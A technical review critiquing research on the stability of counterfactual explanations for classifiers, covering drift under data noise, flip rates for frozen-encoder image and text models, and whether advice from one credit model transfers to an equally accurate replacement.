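Christodoulou and Sun claim that drift rises disproportionately to the loss of accuracy. They argue that the percentage changes can be compared because both quantities are dimensionless. But drift starts at zero by construction, and a percentage increase from near zero can be arbitrarily large. The rate of increase therefore depends on where the comparison starts. For logistic regression with NICE on dataset 4, drift tripled between low and medium noise, then grew by only a quarter between medium and high.

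The paper's example for Adult Income has several problems. It reports that the median drift for the random forest with NICE rose from 36 to 46, about 22%, as accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80. A rise from 36 to 46 is 28%; dividing the difference by 46 instead of 36 gives 22%. Neither median fits the plot cited, where the drift axis runs from 0.6 to 1.8, or the paper's own table, where the medians for this pairing are 0.66, 1.36 and 1.57. The table is better evidence for the paper's point than the example is, since it shows drift more than doubling. Elsewhere the paper calls the Adult medians surprisingly robust to noise, but the plot behind that remark has an axis that reaches 30, which makes a rise from 0.66 to 1.57 hard to see.

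They also tested two altered versions of dataset 3 with problems other than ordinary random noise. One left out some of the variables, as if the modeller didn't know about them, and the other added errors that did not follow a bell curve. Neither changed drift much beyond the effect of ordinary noise. The unusual errors shifted it slightly for the linear models and the forest, and hardly at all for the network.

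### Noise in the test cases

The case for a link between accuracy and drift depends on which data received the noise. Christodoulou and Sun describe making copies of each dataset, adding a different amount of noise to each copy, and then splitting the copies into training and test sets. Taken literally, this means the test cases were noisy too, which would affect both accuracy and drift.

Measured accuracy would fall even if the classifier didn't change. When a share q of the test labels is flipped, a classifier that predicts a share p of the true labels correctly scores p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. With p at 95% and a fifth of the labels flipped, the score drops 18 points to 77%, although the decision boundary is the same.

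The counterfactuals would move too. Under Model A, the applicant with an income of $40,000 and savings of $4,000 is advised to earn $45,000. If noise changes her savings to $5,000, she needs only 3 more points, and her closest counterfactual becomes an income of $43,000 with savings of $5,000. The two counterfactuals are 0.45 apart in weighted distance, almost the length of the original recommendation. The experiment would record this input sensitivity as drift, even though the model has not changed.

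The results are mixed. On dataset 1, the plotted range of the features grows from about ±4 to about ±10, so the noise was large. With a straight-line boundary, the closest counterfactual usually changes one feature and leaves the other at the person's own value. If that value had included so much noise, the integer program's median drift would be unlikely to be only 0.18. Christodoulou and Sun's two illustrated cases also show one original person with several counterfactuals, which suggests that they kept each person's data fixed as they added noise.

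The results on Dataset 4 suggest the opposite. They cover seven pairings of classifier and generator, which include both logistic regressions, the forest, the network and three generators. The median drifts for these pairings all lie between 0.89 and 1.01 at medium noise and between 1.19 and 1.24 at high noise. Such different methods would probably not drift by almost the same amount unless something they shared, such as noise in the people being explained, caused most of the drift.

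Logistic regression's small drift on dataset 1 means that its boundary had not moved far, so it should still classify clean cases well. Yet the accuracies plotted for that dataset fall by about a third. At least the accuracy figures therefore seem to come from noisy test cases, and part of the relation between accuracy and drift probably arises because both change with the noise level.

A more recent benchmark, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), avoids the problem by adding label noise only to the training set. It tests how well counterfactuals for neural networks survive eight kinds of change to the model, including training with 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels flipped. Each method generated counterfactuals once for a fixed set of test people, and the same counterfactuals were then tested on every changed model. The benchmark measures cross-model validity, so its figures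 cannot replace the drift figures here. But the same precaution would work in a study of drift that kept the test set clean, added noise to the training data, and generated new counterfactuals for the same people.

### Comparing the classifiers with each other

In the NICE table, at medium noise, logistic regression has the lowest drift on three datasets, the forest on two and the network on one, where logistic regression has no figure. On every dataset except dataset 1, the highest drift among the classifiers at medium noise is at most 14% above the lowest. On the same datasets, drift is 1.6 to 3 times as high at medium noise as at low noise. Drift here therefore depends much more on how noisy the data are than on which classifier a bank picks. Christodoulou and Sun likewise found that, across all generators, no pairing of classifier and generator was best throughout.

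On Adult Income, both logistic regressions and the forest had very similar accuracy, and the network, whose design Christodoulou and Sun had not tuned, was slightly less accurate. With NICE, logistic regression drifted slightly less than the forest at low and medium noise and slightly more at high noise. The network drifted most at all three levels, as one would expect if accuracy went with stability. With DiCE, however, the network was the most stable at low and medium noise, despite being the least accurate. Its median was 0.58 at low noise, against 0.68 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the forest, and 1.19 at medium noise, against 1.22 and 1.23.

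Christodoulou and Sun report that, with DiCE, logistic regression and the forest differ by 10% on this dataset, but their tables show a difference of about 1%. The plot they refer to has no line for the forest with DiCE. Its lines for logistic regression with DiCE and the forest with NICE differ by about 11% at medium noise, which may be where the 10% comes from. If so, the 10% compares different generators as well as different classifiers.

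On German Credit with NICE, the three classifiers' drift differs by at most 0.06 at low noise, and the forest moves from second-lowest drift to lowest at medium noise. The choice of generator affects drift far more. For logistic regression at low noise, drift was 0.50 with NICE, 0.57 with DiCE, 0.87 with reinforcement learning and 20.98 with the integer program. Christodoulou and Sun conclude that the integer program and reinforcement learning are very unstable on this dataset, though the doubt about scales applies to this conclusion.

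The Give Me Some Credit results are the clearest case against choosing a classifier by accuracy. All four classifiers were about equally accurate at low noise. At high noise the forest matched logistic regression and beat the network, so a bank choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the network. Yet with NICE the forest's median drift was 27% higher than the network's (10.54 versus 8.28). Christodoulou and Sun warn that someone following standard practice could pick a model that makes the explanations worse on average.

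The warning is fair, but the evidence for it is limited. At medium noise the two classifiers are only 3% apart, and at low noise the forest drifts less. The comparison of the forest with logistic regression (10.54 against 9.52) sets a result from NICE against one from the integer program. All three classifiers have NICE results only at low noise, where logistic regression drifts most and the forest least.

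Accuracy is a poor measure of model quality on this dataset, because labelling everyone negative would give about 93%, which is where the plotted accuracies start. If noise flipped a fifth of the labels, that rule's accuracy would drop to 76%, close to the bottom of the plotted range. The forest's lead over the network at high noise might therefore mean that it finds more of the people who will default, or only that it predicts the majority class more often. Christodoulou and Sun acknowledge that accuracy can hide losses in the smaller class, and they checked the counterfactuals separately for people whom the classifier had rightly and wrongly labelled negative. The two groups gave consistent results, which is some reassurance about the drift figures but does not make accuracy a better measure of model quality.

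One of their conclusions does favour neural networks. They write that the network's counterfactuals were the most robust on the dataset with the most features, and connect this with earlier findings that deep learning does well on such data. They seem to mean dataset 4. But in their table for that dataset, logistic regression with the integer program has the lowest drift at every noise level, with 0.22 against 0.38 for the network with NICE at low noise. Their plot for dataset 4 leaves out the integer program. Among the pairings it includes, the network with NICE has the lowest median at high noise, by 0.01.

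The two logistic regressions were equally accurate and equally stable. On German Credit, their accuracy curves overlap and their drifts are 20.98 and 20.99. This is consistent with equal accuracy bringing equal stability, but the two are the same linear model fitted in two ways. The Bayesian version's information about uncertainty in the weights brought no noticeable gain, even when the integer program used all of it.

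The figures support the claim about a single classifier for NICE and DiCE, with the reservation about noisy test cases, but contradict it for the integer program on two real datasets. They do not support the claim about choosing between classifiers, but neither do they show that accuracy and stability are unrelated. The differences are small, and Christodoulou and Sun describe how the classifiers ranked on accuracy for only two real datasets, so a modest link could easily go unnoticed.

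### Random search and one man's advice

One example in the paper is a 28-year-old man in the Adult Income data, a married high-school graduate who worked 40 hours a week in protective services for a local government. He earned more than $50,000, but logistic regression predicted that he earned less. DiCE then produced a counterfactual for him at each of the four lowest noise levels.

| | Actual | Noise 0 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 |
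|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain ($) | 0 | 40,640 | 61,569 | 82,140 | 81,960 |
| Age | 28 | 25 | 25 | 61 | 19 |
| Hours per week | 40 | 44 | 39 | 51 | 47 |
| Marital status | married | never married | divorced | never married | married |

Accuracy fell by less than 10% over these steps, while the capital gain he would have needed doubled. Nobody could use this advice, because three of the four counterfactuals require him to be younger, and the one at the lowest noise level lists him as both a husband and never married.

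DiCE's counterfactuals can drift even when the data barely change, because its search starts from random points. DiCE also has an option that follows the slope of the classifier's score, but it did not work in Christodoulou and Sun's software, so they used the random search throughout. On dataset 1 at low noise, DiCE with logistic regression had a median drift of 0.82. The integer program's drift for the same classifier was 0.00, so the boundary had barely moved. NICE's drift was also 0.00 for nine people out of ten. Because NICE copies values from real cases, even slight noise in the features should have changed its counterfactuals, so the low noise level on this dataset must have been very close to none. The 0.82 is therefore the drift DiCE produces when run twice on nearly the same model.

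At high noise the same pairing drifted by 1.05, and the starting figure of 0.82 was already more than three quarters of that. So the man's four counterfactuals might have looked much the same if DiCE had run four times on a single model. Running DiCE twice at each noise level would have shown whether this was the case. Subtracting 0.82 from 1.05 would not isolate the effect of noise, because distances do not add up that way.

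A second illustration, from Give Me Some Credit, does not have this weakness because it uses the integer program, which has no random start. It follows one applicant's counterfactual under Bayesian logistic regression through the four lowest noise levels, on two of the ten features: the share of available credit in use, and monthly expenses as a share of income. The counterfactual moves away from the applicant and then back, and is closest to the applicant at the highest of the four levels. Christodoulou and Sun give the loss of accuracy as 0.5, which must mean half a percentage point given the range they plot. For this applicant, the advice changed direction several times while accuracy hardly changed. The illustration doesn't show the other eight features, which could have moved differently.

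### Missing pairings and single runs

Some generators failed to find a valid counterfactual for many people. Christodoulou and Sun left those pairings of classifier and generator out of their plots of drift against accuracy, but they state the rule for doing so in two different ways. The text excludes a pairing if more than 10% of its counterfactuals are wrong or missing. A caption includes a pairing if more than 10% are complete, even if it fails for almost 90% of people. Whichever rule they used, they excluded DiCE for the forest on datasets 1 and 2 and for every classifier on Give Me Some Credit, and reinforcement learning for the forest on datasets 3 and 4. On Adult Income, logistic regression with NICE and the forest with DiCE did not stay complete as noise increased. The tables still include their medians at some noise levels, and the comparisons above rely on them.

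If a generator fails mostly for people far from the boundary, its measured drift covers only the easier cases, so a pairing may look steadier as it fails more often. This can change a ranking. Kostrzewa and Zięba address the problem by reporting separately how often a method returns an answer, how often the original model accepts that answer, and how often the changed models do. On a wine quality dataset, one of their methods had a cross-model validity of 93.1%, close to one of the best, but only 72.8% of its counterfactuals worked on the original model. Counting the failures, the method gave counterfactuals that worked on both the original and changed models in 67.8% of cases, which was worse than using the nearest real case with the better outcome.

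The other gap is that Christodoulou and Sun mention no repeated training runs, so each median seems to rest on one trained model per noise level. This matters little for ordinary logistic regression but a good deal for a network, as in Miller and Blume's simulation. On dataset 1 at low noise, where the data had hardly changed, the network with NICE had a median drift of 0.20, while logistic regression and the forest had none. A different random start in training would explain the network's drift. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that networks retrained on the same data with only a new seed disagreed with the original on 4.57% of test predictions on average. To separate this effect from that of changing the labels, they reused the original seed whenever they changed them.

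Significance tests don't make up for the missing runs. Christodoulou and Sun compared the pairings person by person, with a signed-rank test and a Bayesian model, and found strong support for almost every difference. On dataset 4 at high noise, a gap of about 0.03 between medians near 1.2 had a p-value below 0.001. With 1,650 people in the test set, even a tiny difference can reach that level. But all 1,650 counterfactuals for a pairing come from the same trained model, so the test can show that this forest drifted more than this network, but not that forests generally do. A forest trained on another draw of the noise might drift less than the network.

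For this reason, Kostrzewa and Zięba count trained models instead of people. They trained five networks per dataset from different random starts, averaged the results within each network, and reported how much the five averages varied. Testing the Give Me Some Credit result this way would mean training perhaps five forests and five networks at high noise and checking whether the gap between 10.54 and 8.28 is larger than the spread within each group. Their benchmark can't answer this question because every original model in it is a neural network with the same two-layer design.

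## Image and text classifiers matched on accuracy

Unlike Christodoulou and Sun, Gemou and colleagues deliberately matched classifiers on accuracy. For each of five image and text datasets, they picked the two classifiers closest in accuracy and compared their flip rates, the share of inputs for which a search could change the classifier's decision. Flip rates reflect how near counterfactuals are to the inputs, so the results bear on stability only indirectly.

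### A frozen encoder and a linear head

Each classifier has two parts. The encoder is a large network, already trained on other data, that turns an image or a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Gemou and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only a small linear head on top of each. The head gives class c the score

h_c(z) = w_c · z + b_c

where z is the vector, w_c the weights for that class and b_c a constant. The class with the highest score is the decision, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in the space of vectors, however complicated it would look in terms of pixels or words.

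The search changes the vector, not the picture or the text. Its target is the class with the second-highest score, and each step moves in the direction that raises that score fastest while staying within a fixed radius of the starting point. Within a dataset, the radius, step size and number of steps are the same for every classifier.

The two simple datasets are Shapes, which has computer-drawn geometric figures, and MNIST, which has handwritten digits. The others are chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, positive and negative film reviews from IMDb, and MM-IMDb, which pairs film posters with plot summaries. The last column of the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest flip rates for each encoder, in the order the encoders are listed. These figures come from a second test, in which Gemou and colleagues kept the encoder and retrained only the head.

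| Dataset | Closest pair of encoders | Accuracy gap | Flip-rate gap | Range when only the head is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.12, 0.22 |
| Shapes | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.13, 0.11 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22, 0.06 |
| IMDb | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.33, 0.10 |
| MM-IMDb | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17, 0.13 |

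On MNIST, two classifiers differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in flip rate. Gemou and colleagues also matched encoders on cross-entropy loss, which reflects how confident each prediction is. The loss gaps were 0.08 or less, and the flip-rate gaps were the same.

### The same radius for different vectors

The weak point in the comparison between encoders is that it uses the same search radius for all of them. If every vector from an encoder were multiplied by 10 and the head's weights were divided by 10, the scores, accuracy and loss would stay the same, but every input would be ten times as far from the boundary. A search with a fixed radius would then find far fewer flips.

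Real encoders differ in scale. In *UNIC*, Sarıyıldız, Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2024) measured encoders that share one design, ViT-Base, and one set of training images. The average vector had a length of 66.6 for DINO and 23.3 for DeiT-III. The spread of the vectors matters more here, and each coordinate had a typical spread of 2.2 for DINO and 0.5 for DeiT-III. With 768 coordinates, a typical image is therefore about 61 units from the average image under DINO and 14 under DeiT-III. A search radius of 5 would cover 8% of that distance for DINO and 36% for DeiT-III. Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* when they trained one network to imitate several encoders. They first subtracted each encoder's mean and divided by its standard deviation, because otherwise a single encoder would have dominated the training.

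Gemou and colleagues describe no such step in their search procedure. They did rescale their measure of how close the target class's real cases are, which changed the correlations by less than 0.02, but this does not change the search radius. They also tried other radii, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, though it shifted more than when they changed the optimiser. But they applied each new radius to every model, so this check would not have removed a difference in scale either.

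The search radius may also suit the two language encoders poorly, because it uses straight-line distance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that plain language models often concentrate much of their variation in a few coordinates, which then dominate that distance. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one of 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance. Measures less sensitive to large coordinates worked clearly better for some encoders, including RoBERTa. For such an encoder, a radius can be large compared with the spread of the vectors in most directions but small in the few along which they vary most.

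The gaps of 0.65 and 0.53 could therefore come partly from units of measurement. It's hard to tell how much without scaling the radius to each encoder's spread.

### Retraining only the head

Keeping the encoder fixed removes this problem, because every head then works on the same vectors. Gemou and colleagues trained several heads on each of 23 encoders or combinations of encoders, changing only the random starting weights. Across the 23 cases, the median gap between the highest and lowest flip rates was 0.22, and accuracy varied by at most 0.02 in 20 of them. For BERT on film reviews, the flip rate varied by 0.33 while accuracy was the same to two decimal places. The widest range, 0.59, came from ViT combined with RoBERTa on MM-IMDb, where accuracy varied by 0.02. The DINOv2 encoder on chest X-rays also had one of the larger ranges, 0.36, but its accuracy varied by 0.14, so this result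 is not evidence about equally accurate classifiers.

These are differences between the highest and lowest values, so they would grow if Gemou and colleagues trained more heads. Even so, they matter for comparing encoders. BERT and RoBERTa differ by 0.19, which is less than the difference between BERT's own heads, so a different choice of heads might have closed or reversed the gap. The same is true of CLIP and SigLIP2. On MNIST and Shapes, retraining the head changes the flip rate much less than switching encoders does.

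The published error bars don't reflect this. Gemou and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.009 over five random seeds for the gap between BERT and RoBERTa. The seeds probably changed something other than the head, because BERT's heads can differ by 0.33 and a new head for each seed should have made the gap vary far more.

It is odd that the starting weights matter so much, because a linear head trained with cross-entropy is a form of logistic regression, and plain logistic regression gave the same result every time in Miller and Blume's simulation. Theory also predicts a single answer where a flat boundary can separate the training cases perfectly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that training without regularisation moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest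 training case. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), this holds whatever the starting weights. But this convergence is very slow, and the boundary keeps moving long after every training case is classified correctly. Gemou and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide when to stop, after at most 100 passes through the data, so their heads may have stopped at different points on the way to the same boundary. If so, longer training could reduce the spread, though the spread would still matter because stopping early is common practice.

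The comparison with support vector machines, which find the maximum-margin boundary directly, fits this explanation. Heads closer to that boundary tended to have higher flip rates. On MNIST, the correlation between a head's flip rate and the difference between its average margin and the support vector machine's was −0.97. The maximized margin is only the distance to the nearest cases, so a larger one need not make the boundary harder to reach from the rest.

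Suppose the positive cases are at (1, 0) and (1, 4) and the negative ones at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line through zero, and every case is 1 away from it. The perpendicular bisector between the two class averages also makes no errors. Two of the cases are 0.45 from that line and the other two are 4.02 away, so the average distance is 2.24. A search with a radius of 1.5 could flip all four cases under the first boundary but only two under the second. Training tends to start toward the second boundary, and strong regularisation keeps it there.

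Gemou and colleagues also varied the regularisation, which penalises large weights. This changed the average distance to the boundary but barely affected accuracy, and the flip rate fell as the distance grew. Part of that fall might come from the search, because the length of each step in their update is proportional to the size of the target class's weights. Halving all the weights and constants leaves every decision the same but halves the step length, so the search may run out of steps before it reaches the boundary, even though the boundary has not moved.

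### From flip rate to cross-model validity

Counterfactuals from one head may fail on another with the same flip rate, as Model A's did on Model C. But a difference in flip rate between two heads on one encoder does limit cross-model validity, if we assume that the search finds every flip within the radius and that the heads agree about the original inputs. Suppose head A has a flip rate of 80% and head B one of 47%, a gap as wide as the widest between BERT's heads. For at least 33% of inputs, A has a counterfactual within the radius but B makes the same decision everywhere within it, so A's counterfactual fails on B. At least 33 of every 80 counterfactuals from A would therefore fail, which puts cross-model validity at 59% or lower, even though the two heads could be equally accurate.

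The assumption matters, though, because the search can miss flips. Gemou and colleagues could have tested cross-model validity directly by giving each head the counterfactuals found for the others. They already had the vectors and heads, so the test would have taken almost no extra work.

### Boundary distance and support

With a linear head, nobody needs a search to find out how far away the boundary is. The distance from z to the boundary between its own class y and the target class y′ is

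d(z) = (h_y(z) − h_y′(z)) / ‖w_y − w_y′‖

or the lead in score divided by the size of the difference in weights. Gemou and colleagues use boundary distance as one predictor of whether an input flips. Their other predictor is target-class support,

r_k(z) = the distance from z to its k-th nearest real case of class y′

where a smaller value means better support. They tried values of k from 5 to 50, and the results changed little.

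On held-out inputs, accuracy and loss explained little of the variation in flips and in how far the vectors moved. Boundary distance explained much more, and adding support improved the predictions further. If accuracy enters as one number per model, it cannot explain why one film review flips and another does not, so its weak result is not very surprising. Boundary distance predicts flips almost by definition, since a flip within the radius is possible only if the boundary lies within it.

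It is not exactly true because the search does not take the shortest route to the boundary. That route is along w_y′ − w_y, which raises the target's score while lowering the current class's score. The search only aims to raise the target's score, so it moves along w_y′. Suppose a head for film reviews has weights (−1, 0) for negative and (1, 0) for positive, with no constants. A review at (−0.9, 0) is 0.9 from the boundary, so a search with a radius of 1 flips it. Adding 1 to the second weight of both classes gives (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The difference between the weights has not changed, so the boundary and all the probabilities stay the same. But the search now moves diagonally and would have to travel 1.27 to cross the boundary, which is more than its radius, so it fails.

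This could happen in the retraining experiment. When a two-class head trains on cross-entropy without regularisation, each update adds to one class's weights exactly what it subtracts from the other's, so the sum of the two sets of weights stays at its random initial value. The sum doesn't affect decisions, but it does affect the counterfactual search. Its effect shrinks as training increases the difference between the two sets of weights, and the link that Gemou and colleagues found between boundary distance and flip rate suggests that the boundaries did move. The share of inputs with d(z) below the radius would still be the cleaner measure.

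The standard search does not use the data, so support, meaning the presence of real cases nearby, can neither cause nor prevent a flip. It can help predict flips only because it correlates with something else, such as the position of the boundary. It matters instead for judging the result. Gemou and colleagues call a flip supported if it ends near enough to real cases of the new class. The rate of supported flips closely followed the overall flip rate, so the models with more flips also had more useful ones. Chest X-rays had more failed searches and fewer supported flips than the other datasets.

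Another search was drawn towards real cases of the target class. In one example, the standard search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped 11.32 from the nearest 3, while the new search succeeded and ended 6.06 away. The new search also used a step size and radius based on typical distances in the data, so the attraction to real cases may not fully explain the improvement.

Even a supported flip is a point in vector space, and the encoder may not place any picture there. Distances don't carry over to pictures either. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) predict that, for very slight pixel changes of equal size, a change in the most sensitive direction moves an image encoder's vector 130 to 220 times as far as one in a random direction. The prediction fails even before the change reaches one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A short move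 in vector space could correspond to an obviously different picture or to a change that nobody would notice, which would not explain to a patient why a program found pneumonia.

The retraining results, the stronger half of the study, show that accuracy does not determine how easily a fixed search can change a classifier's decisions, even when the data and the encoder are the same. The differences between encoders support the same conclusion, but their size is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison on a common scale.

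### Reaching one hand movement from another

Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, report a result that seems to go further: counterfactuals were harder to find for more accurate classifiers. They used recordings from 34 healthy volunteers who wore a sensor glove while making six kinds of hand movement, such as moving a clothes peg or turning a cube. For each of the 15 pairs of movements, they trained five classifiers to tell the two apart, one for each of five splits of the volunteers. The 75 classifiers had an average accuracy of 97%. They then used four counterfactual generators to try to turn typical examples of one movement into the other, 900 times per pair. A pair's reachability is the share of these attempts that succeeded.

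Across the 15 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and reachability was −0.37 (p = 0.18). Zaidi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not significant but call the trend "clear and disquieting", which is too strong. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.74 to 0.18, and even that assumes the pairs are independent, although each movement appears in five of them. Without the four least reachable pairs, three of which involve the clothes peg, the correlation becomes positive, at about +0.19.

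The result also depends on the generator. Two generators, which made 810 of the 900 attempts for each pair, replace parts of a recording with segments from real recordings of the other movement. The other two adjust the recording in whatever way changes the classifier's output. The correlations, calculated separately for each generator from the published success rates, are about −0.14 and −0.50 for the first two and +0.17 and −0.36 for the others.

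Each point in this comparison is a different task, so the comparison is a poor guide to choosing between classifiers for the same task. Movements that look very different are easy to tell apart, and, unsurprisingly, inserting segments of one into the other rarely produces a convincing example. When a bank compares two models on the same applicants, differences between tasks can't explain the results.

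The classifiers were 98.9% accurate on two pairs of movements in the results table: the peg movement versus a counter-clockwise turn of the large cube, and that turn versus touching the fingertips. Reachability was 11% for the first pair and 49% for the second. The two generators that adjust recordings freely succeeded at least 87% of the time on both pairs. The two that use real segments succeeded 4% and 1% of the time on the first pair, and 49% and 39% on the second. Successful counterfactuals for the first pair were also much further from typical examples of the target movement, at an average distance of 23.5 compared with 3.5 for the second.

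## Replacing a credit model with an equally accurate one

When a bank replaces its credit model with an equally accurate one, some applicants will still be acting on advice from the old model. Pawelczyk and colleagues were among the first to test directly whether the new model would accept applicants who followed that advice. They generated counterfactuals for one classifier and checked whether other classifiers with error rates within 0.05 of it also accepted them.

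The experiments used the Give Me Some Credit and HELOC datasets, keeping only the 8,291 HELOC applications with no missing values. The classifiers were linear models and random forests. Some counterfactuals were tested on models of the same kind with different settings. Others were generated for a linear model and tested on a forest, or the reverse.

### Closest and data-supported advice

Two of the three generators look for closest counterfactuals. One samples points at growing distances from the applicant until the classifier accepts one. The other solves an integer program and works only for linear models. The third, which Pawelczyk and colleagues developed themselves, looks for data-supported counterfactuals. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short code and then rebuilds the record from that code. The generator searches among codes close to the applicant's,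 so the records it rebuilds should look like real ones.

The transfer measure is

T = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x̃ᵢ) = g(x̃ᵢ)]

where x̃ᵢ is the counterfactual made for person i with the old model f, g is the new model, and the bracket counts 1 when their decisions match. Since f accepts all of these counterfactuals, T is the cross-model validity.

The data-supported counterfactuals transferred better than the closest ones to almost all the models, but on HELOC they did slightly worse when transferred from a forest to linear models. The paper shows the rates only as curves, so the direction of the advantage is clearer than its size. It does not explain the HELOC exception. The reason may be that the data-supported search also stops at the first acceptable record it finds. That record may lie only just past the forest's boundary, which leaves no margin if the linear model's boundary is in a different place.

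T can also make transfer look easier than it is. On Give Me Some Credit, a model that approves everybody has an error rate of only about 7%. Such a model could easily be within 0.05 of the original, and it would accept every counterfactual. More generally, T includes successes where the new model would have approved the person without any changes. Testing only people whom both models refuse would avoid this, but the paper describes no such restriction. The comparison between generators is less affected, because they are all tested on the same new models.

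One applicant from Give Me Some Credit, aged 36 with three dependants, shows how different the advice can be.

| | Actual | Closest, by sampling | Closest, by integer program | Data-supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Times 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Times 90 or more days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
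| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The integer program recommends one fewer payment 30–59 days late and two more payments 60–89 days late. It would add late payments only if the linear model counted them in the applicant's favor, probably because the model could not separate the effects of the three kinds of lateness. An equally accurate model might easily give the same feature the opposite sign, and following this advice would then hurt the applicant. The data-supported counterfactual has no late payments, like most people whom the model correctly approved. Another model is more likely to approve it, but the applicant cannot follow it because that would require undoing seven late payments.

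It also changes much more than the other two, which complicates the main finding. The data-supported counterfactuals might transfer better because they resemble real cases, or because they lie further past the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not compare them with closest counterfactuals pushed equally far. Hamman and colleagues' retraining results on HELOC suggest that distance past the boundary matters a good deal.

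### The price of data support

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how much an applicant would have to change, in percentiles. Moving from the 40th percentile of income to the 60th counts as 0.2. They recorded both the sum of these shifts across the features and the largest single shift. The data-supported counterfactuals tended to require larger shifts by both measures on both datasets.

They also prove that, under ideal conditions, requiring data support at most doubles the counterfactual's distance from the applicant. Suppose the autoencoder is perfect, so it reproduces the applicant's own record exactly and that record counts as realistic. Take the closest counterfactual, and let the data-supported one be the realistic record nearest to it. The record chosen can't be further from the closest counterfactual than the applicant is. By the triangle inequality, the data-supported counterfactual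 is therefore at most twice the minimum distance from the applicant.

The proof also assumes that the classifier approves the realistic record it ends up with, which is a strong assumption. For the applicant whom Model A refused, the closest counterfactual, an income of $45,000, is 0.5 away. The data-supported one, with an income of $46,000 and savings of $6,000, is 1.1 away, 2.2 times as far. The bound fails because the applicant, whom the bank refuses, is closer to the $45,000 counterfactual than this record is. If the data has a wide gap between refused and approved people, requiring data support can add as much distance as the gap itself.

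### What it costs to satisfy two models

A second result bounds the average distance that people must move to satisfy two classifiers at once. It covers everyone whom at least one of them refuses. In the simplest case, which includes linear classifiers, it can be written as

average cost ≤ α (B_f + B_g + Δ), with B_f = π(2m − s₁) + (1 − π)s₀

and B_g defined in the same way for the other classifier.

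The factor α converts missing points into distance, so someone whose larger shortfall is s points never has to move further than αs. B_f is a pessimistic estimate of how far short people fall under f. Here π is the share of refused people who would have repaid, s₁ is their average shortfall, s₀ is the average shortfall of those rightly refused, and m is the largest shortfall of anyone refused. If π is 0.2, s₁ is 2, s₀ is 5 and m is 10, then B_f is 7.6, while the true average shortfall is 4.4.

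Δ is the average absolute difference between the two classifiers' scores, |f(x) − g(x)|. It appears because an applicant has to make up the larger of two shortfalls, and the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. The applicant is 5 points short under Model A and 3 points short under Model B, so she needs (5 + 3 + 2)/2 = 5 points.

The bound does not depend directly on overall error, because people whom both models approve need no counterfactual. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. One refuses 80 people who would have repaid and approves 20 who default, while the other refuses 20 who would have repaid and approves 80 who default. They are equally accurate, but π and the shortfalls can be very different, and so can the bound.

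Δ does not capture every kind of disagreement. In the three-rule example, rule f looks only at income and rule g only at savings. The applicant at (−1, −1) is one point short under both, so she adds nothing to Δ. But she must raise her income to satisfy f and her savings to satisfy g, so she has to move 1.41 to satisfy both, compared with 1 to satisfy either. α includes this extra distance, since it is 1 for each rule alone and 1.41 for the pair.

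The bound is also loose. When the two classifiers are identical, Δ is zero but B_f still counts twice. A large bound therefore doesn't mean that satisfying both models requires a large change to the input.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also try to prove when closest counterfactuals will require less extra change than data-supported ones if a second model is introduced. The proof fails because it assumes that satisfying both models takes at least as much change as the sum of the changes needed to satisfy each one separately, which is false when the models are identical. The evidence that data-supported counterfactuals transfer better therefore comes only from the experiments.

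### Searching across a whole Rashomon set

Generators that look for advice accepted by many models can address the problem more directly. ElliCE, the method of Turbal and colleagues, does this for a Rashomon set, the set of nearly optimal models. It starts by training one model and approximating the set with an ellipsoid, whose matrix H measures how fast the loss rises as the weights change. For any candidate x, ElliCE then calculates the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid would give:

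worst score = θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

where θ̂ holds the trained model's weights and ε is the tolerance. Finally it looks for the closest x whose worst score still passes the threshold. One version searches freely, and another picks the nearest real case that passes. For neural networks, ElliCE lets only the weights of the last layer vary.

A linear model fitted to the four cases in the three-rule data by squared error, with a penalty of 1 and outcomes coded as +1 and −1, gives a score of 0.286(x₁ + x₂). The points (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both score 0.286. With ε = 0.1, the subtracted term reduces the worst score to 0.217 for the first point and −0.038 for the second, so ElliCE would reject the second. ElliCE can therefore favour regions with data without a separate rule for doing so.

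Turbal and colleagues tested ElliCE on nine datasets, including HELOC and German Credit, after balancing the classes. They compared it with the interval method, which guards against any small change in the weights, and with T:Rex, the method of Hamman and colleagues. All three generators chose counterfactuals from the training data. The robustness score is stricter than T because a counterfactual counts only if every test model accepts it. In the results below, the test models were neural networks whose weights Turbal and colleagues had changed to raise the training loss by almost 10%.

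| Dataset | ElliCE | Interval method | T:Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 100%, distance 5.06 | 96%, distance 5.70 | 0%, distance 2.77 |
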